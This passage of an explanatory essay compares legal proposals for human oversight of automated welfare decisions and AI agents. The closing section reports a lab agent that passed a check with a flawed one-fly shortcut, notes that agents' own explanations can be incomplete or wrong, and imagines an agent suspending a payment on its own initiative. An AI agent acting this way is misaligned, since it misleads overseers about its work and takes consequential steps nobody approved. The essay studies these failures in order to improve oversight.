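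They trace the lists behind the "MABA-MABA trap", which divide tasks by whether people or machines do them better, to one that Paul Fitts made for air traffic control in 1951. A naval accident shows how such a division can fail. In 2017 the captain of the USS *John McCain*, an American destroyer, distrusted its error-prone navigation system, so he used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this mode removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations take over the steering without realising it. The screen showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

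The manual mode and the tiny type made it dangerous here for a person to take over from an unreliable computer, although a list of human strengths would support doing so. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system on other destroyers.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what role the human overseer should serve before they design the rest of the requirement. They list nine roles, and one person may have several. The welfare agency examples are invented.

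| Role | What the official might do |
|---|---|
| Correction | Grant the claim because of the employer's letter, or correct a bias against some claimants |
| Resilience | Decide claims by hand when the model breaks down |
| Justification | Give the woman reasons for the refusal |
| Dignity | Treat her as a person and not just a record |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, or take the blame for someone else's |
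| Stand-in | Serve as proof that the agency has done something about automation |
| Friction | Slow the model down, so that it can't refuse thousands of people overnight |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job |
| Interface | Enter claimants' answers and explain the software's jargon |

These roles need different powers. An official who gives reasons for decisions needs to understand the model, but doesn't need the power to overrule it. An official who is there only to take the blame needs neither. If a statute requires "human review" without specifying the role, an agency can choose whichever is cheapest.

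Crootof and colleagues suggest that regulators could make organisations declare what role the human plays, and fine those that describe it falsely. This would also show when the human is there to protect jobs. A profession may defend its place in the process by claiming to catch errors, when a better algorithm might catch more.

Once the role is clear, lawmakers can regulate the conditions for doing it well. American railway rules do this in detail for automatic train control. Designers must place displays close to the controls that affect them, use no more than seven colours and give the operator timely feedback on what the system has done and why. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so they can later compare them with experience.

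A welfare rule in the same style might require the screen to show the date of the payroll entry beside the "refuse" button. The agency would also have to record and then test its assumption that an official can check a file in ninety seconds.

Good screens don't help much if the organisation punishes people for using their judgement. In many American states, doctors must consult software that scores a patient's risk before they can prescribe opioids. The company that makes the software insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's diagnosis, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. The welfare official faces a milder version of this problem if overrides count against her in an appraisal.

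Crootof and colleagues admit that rules this detailed are expensive and that audits or other measures may sometimes work better. They also take their models from railways, nuclear power and medical devices, where failures can kill and the purpose of the rules is fairly clear. Design standards are much harder to write for oversight that is meant to protect dignity.

Critics said the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act left nobody responsible for the combined system of person and machine. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by giving deployers their own duties, but an agency that buys its model still shares responsibility with the provider.

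### What an overseer needs, and who checks her

Other proposals concentrate on reducing risk. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can do something that changes the system or its effects. The courteous official who couldn't alter the refusal lacked this power, as does anyone with a broken stop button.
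- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response. An official who sees only a score doesn't.
- **Self-control.** She can decide what to do and carry it out. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander defeats this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. An official who mainly wants to finish forty files before lunch may not.

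Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together are enough to make her morally responsible. If the agency's software prevented the official from opening the employer's letter, she wasn't responsible for missing it, and the agency didn't have effective oversight. The agency therefore can't both cite her review to defend its system and blame her for the refusal.

The conditions are harder to apply when nothing is obviously missing. The official who corrected 400 errors and added 450 may have had the file, enough time and good intentions. Sterz and colleagues could say that she must have known too little, but the agency would only discover this by measuring her results. Intentions are even harder to inspect, so a law would probably do better to regulate targets and appraisals than intentions themselves.

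Johann Laux wants oversight rules to anticipate that overseers will make mistakes or have bad incentives, so that the law doesn't depend on finding good ones. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea he takes from democratic theory. Democracies limit what people in power can do and make them answer to others, because they don't assume those people will be wise and honest.

Lawmakers could require the agency's officials to give reasons for following the model as well as for overriding it, and require someone outside the department to decide a sample of their cases again. This is sensible given how often reviewers fail in experiments. But the outside checkers can fail too, and at some point the agency has to stop adding people and accept the remaining errors.

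Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a way to divide the work. The paper came out of a seminar that brought together computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, and Laux is one of its authors. It distinguishes the task from the oversight of that task, and divides oversight into at least three layers:

| Layer | General purpose | At the welfare agency |
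|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop single outputs before they do harm | Someone stops the woman's refusal after reading the letter |
| Systemic | Change the system or the way people use it | An analyst sees refusals jump and has the payroll register updated |
| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer finds that the agency deletes its logs too early and orders it to stop |

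In the paper's example of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the radiologists who use the tool to make diagnoses are part of the task, and a senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses provides the oversight. By analogy, the welfare official who decides claims with the model's help is part of what the agency must oversee, though she is easily mistaken for the overseer. The agency needs someone else to watch how she and the model work together.

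Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of what an agency can expect from an overseer. The least ambitious is that she only takes over when the system fails. The second is that she detects its errors. The most ambitious is that she corrects its errors and keeps its correct outputs, so that the two together do better than either could alone. An agency could reasonably promise parliament the first level while it is still testing whether its officials can achieve the third.

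The layers could also weaken one another. The official may check less carefully because an analyst is watching the figures, and the analyst may assume that officials catch individual mistakes. Adding people does not guarantee better oversight, as the pairs in Skitka's flight experiment showed.

### The case for less oversight

If a machine makes better decisions than the people who check it, a law could bar those people from intervening. In an unpublished 2022 manuscript, which Crootof and colleagues quote, Lobel argued for "a prohibition on humans entering the loop" where their entry would reduce the benefits of automation and risk error and bias.

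Crootof and colleagues knew of no such ban in 2023, but workers' compensation tables are a similar precedent. They fix the payment for a given injury and don't allow individual adjustments.

In the earlier example with a 99% accurate model, the official corrected 40 errors but added 198, so forbidding her to override the model would prevent a net 158 errors. It would also free her to answer the telephone or help people fill in their forms.

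Himmelreich makes a milder proposal, that people commit in advance to following AI. If the official could make an exception whenever a case seemed easy to her, her misjudgement of which cases are hard would affect her decisions again.

An official's commitment to follow the model needn't cover every claim, as long as the exceptions don't depend on how confident she feels. In an earlier example, the model was wrong in 2 of the 972 refusals it recommended without an employer's letter, but in 18 of the 28 with one. The official could commit to following the model whenever there is no letter and spend her time on the other 28 files. If she would otherwise have overturned 1% of the 970 correct refusals without a letter, the commitment prevents about ten errors. But she also loses any chance to correct the two wrong refusals in that group.

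One reply to Lobel and Himmelreich is that people disagree about what makes a decision better. A model designed to minimise overpayments may make fewer of them than officials do and still refuse more people who are entitled to money. A law requiring automation would then settle a political dispute without appearing to.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats accuracy as purely technical, but it isn't a reason to leave the question to the official. Crootof and colleagues raise the same problem about human oversight, because other people might define fairness differently and it is unclear why one overseer's view should count. If people disagree about the goal, parliament or a public process like Green's is better placed to settle it than an individual official.

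Another reply is that the figures may omit the machine's errors. Suppose the agency tests its model by comparing its results with the payroll register. The model uses the same register, so the test counts the decision to refuse the woman as correct.

Suppose the model makes 400 errors in 10,000 claims, but the test detects only 100 because the register is wrong in the other 300 cases. The model seems to be 99% accurate but is actually 96% accurate. An official with access to the letters corrects 40% of all the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the 9,600 correct outputs.

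| | What really happens | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 160 | 40 |
| Errors added | 96 | 216 |
| Net effect of her review | 64 fewer errors | 176 more errors |

Under the test, 120 of her best corrections count as mistakes because they contradict the register. A legislature that relied on the test might forbid her from overriding the model, in which case 64 more people would get the wrong decision.

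A model's errors can go unmeasured, which is a reason to test it against something other than its own data, for example by having independent staff investigate a random sample of claims. Unmeasured errors aren't a general reason to keep officials, because officials can make them too. If the model still does better than the official in such a test, and everyone agrees on what counts as a correct decision, the case for keeping the official to correct it is weak.

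### How the proposals compare

Much of the disagreement between these proposals comes from different goals for oversight. Several can be combined. For instance, the report that Green wants could state the official's role and include an independent test of her work.

| Proposal | When oversight is valuable | What the welfare agency must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | When evidence shows that it works, for a system the public has approved | Publish its evidence and win approval before using the model | Delays good systems as well as bad ones |
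| Crootof and colleagues | When the person can perform a stated role, which need not be correction | Declare the official's role and design her job around it | Expensive, and hard to specify for roles such as dignity |
| Sterz and colleagues | When it reduces risk | Give her power, information, a manageable job and no reason to look away | Meeting the conditions is hard to prove |
| Laux | When institutions allow for overseers' failures | Have others check her work | The checkers can fail too |
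| Gaube and colleagues | When it makes harm less likely or less severe | Assign different people to single claims, patterns and legal duties | Each layer may rely on the others |
| Lobel | When people don't make a better system worse | Keep officials out where the model does better | Depends on a fair measure of "better" |
| Himmelreich | When people can tell which cases need their judgement | Have officials commit to following the model in defined cases | Gives up corrections in those cases |

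### Agents that take many steps

For each claim, the welfare model produces one recommendation, which an official can accept or reject. An AI agent is harder to check because it receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using tools such as databases and web browsers. Its user therefore delegates the choice of procedure as well as the work.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers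 found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

A welfare agent could likewise look up a different person with the same name and still be right to refuse the applicant, who isn't entitled to money. Anyone who checked only the result would miss the error, and the same mistake might later deny money to someone who is entitled to it.

Checking the whole process takes time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An agent's own explanation can't replace reading the log, because it may be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

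Requiring an official to approve every step doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to process a claim, gets each one right 99% of the time, and reaches a wrong result if any step fails. If the failures are independent, all 20 steps succeed 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%, so roughly 18 claims in 100 go wrong. An official who spent ninety seconds checking each step would need half an hour per claim, which leaves little reason to use the agent.

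Passi and Singh divide oversight of agents into *steering* before the work starts, *monitoring* while it goes on and *auditing* afterwards. Steering includes limiting which files an agent can open and which actions need permission. For monitoring, they recommend a few well-chosen signals rather than a stream of raw data. One researcher in the laboratory looked at a plot of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate when it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier. A welfare official might get a similar warning from a screen showing the name, birth date and last update of every record the agent had used.

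They want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for making this possible. The agency, for example, should secure access to an agent's logs before buying it, and decide who may halt it. The study is good evidence of how agents' mistakes can escape notice, but it used test tasks in a laboratory, so we can't infer from it how often this would happen in a benefits office.

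All four legal approaches can still apply to agents, but some fit better than others. Suppose the agency gives the woman's claim to an agent. The agent finds the wage in the payroll register, emails the employer and gets no reply. It then suspends her housing supplement as a precaution and drafts a refusal of income support for an official to sign.

A rule that a person must take part, like Article 22 of the GDPR, could apply to the suspension as well as the refusal, because stopping a payment has a legal effect of its own. The agency might overlook this if it treats only the refusal as a decision. If the official signs the refusal after reading only the agent's summary, she also depends on what the agent included.

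Laws that reserve the final decision to a person have the same problem. The official can decide the claim properly only if she can open the original documents and ask for more. Otherwise the agent settles much of the case by choosing which evidence she sees.

A right to review on request adapts more easily, since the woman can contest the refusal no matter how many steps led to it. The reviewer would need the agent's log to find out what went wrong. Some steps can't be reversed even if her complaint succeeds, such as telling a former employer that she is claiming benefits.

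Duties to supervise the system are the closest match, because they cover its design and operation as well as its final output. Software that decides who is eligible for benefits is generally high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so once those duties apply, an agent doing this work would have to be built so that people can monitor and stop it. If the overseer stopped the agent just after it had suspended the housing supplement, a safe stop would also have to restore that payment.
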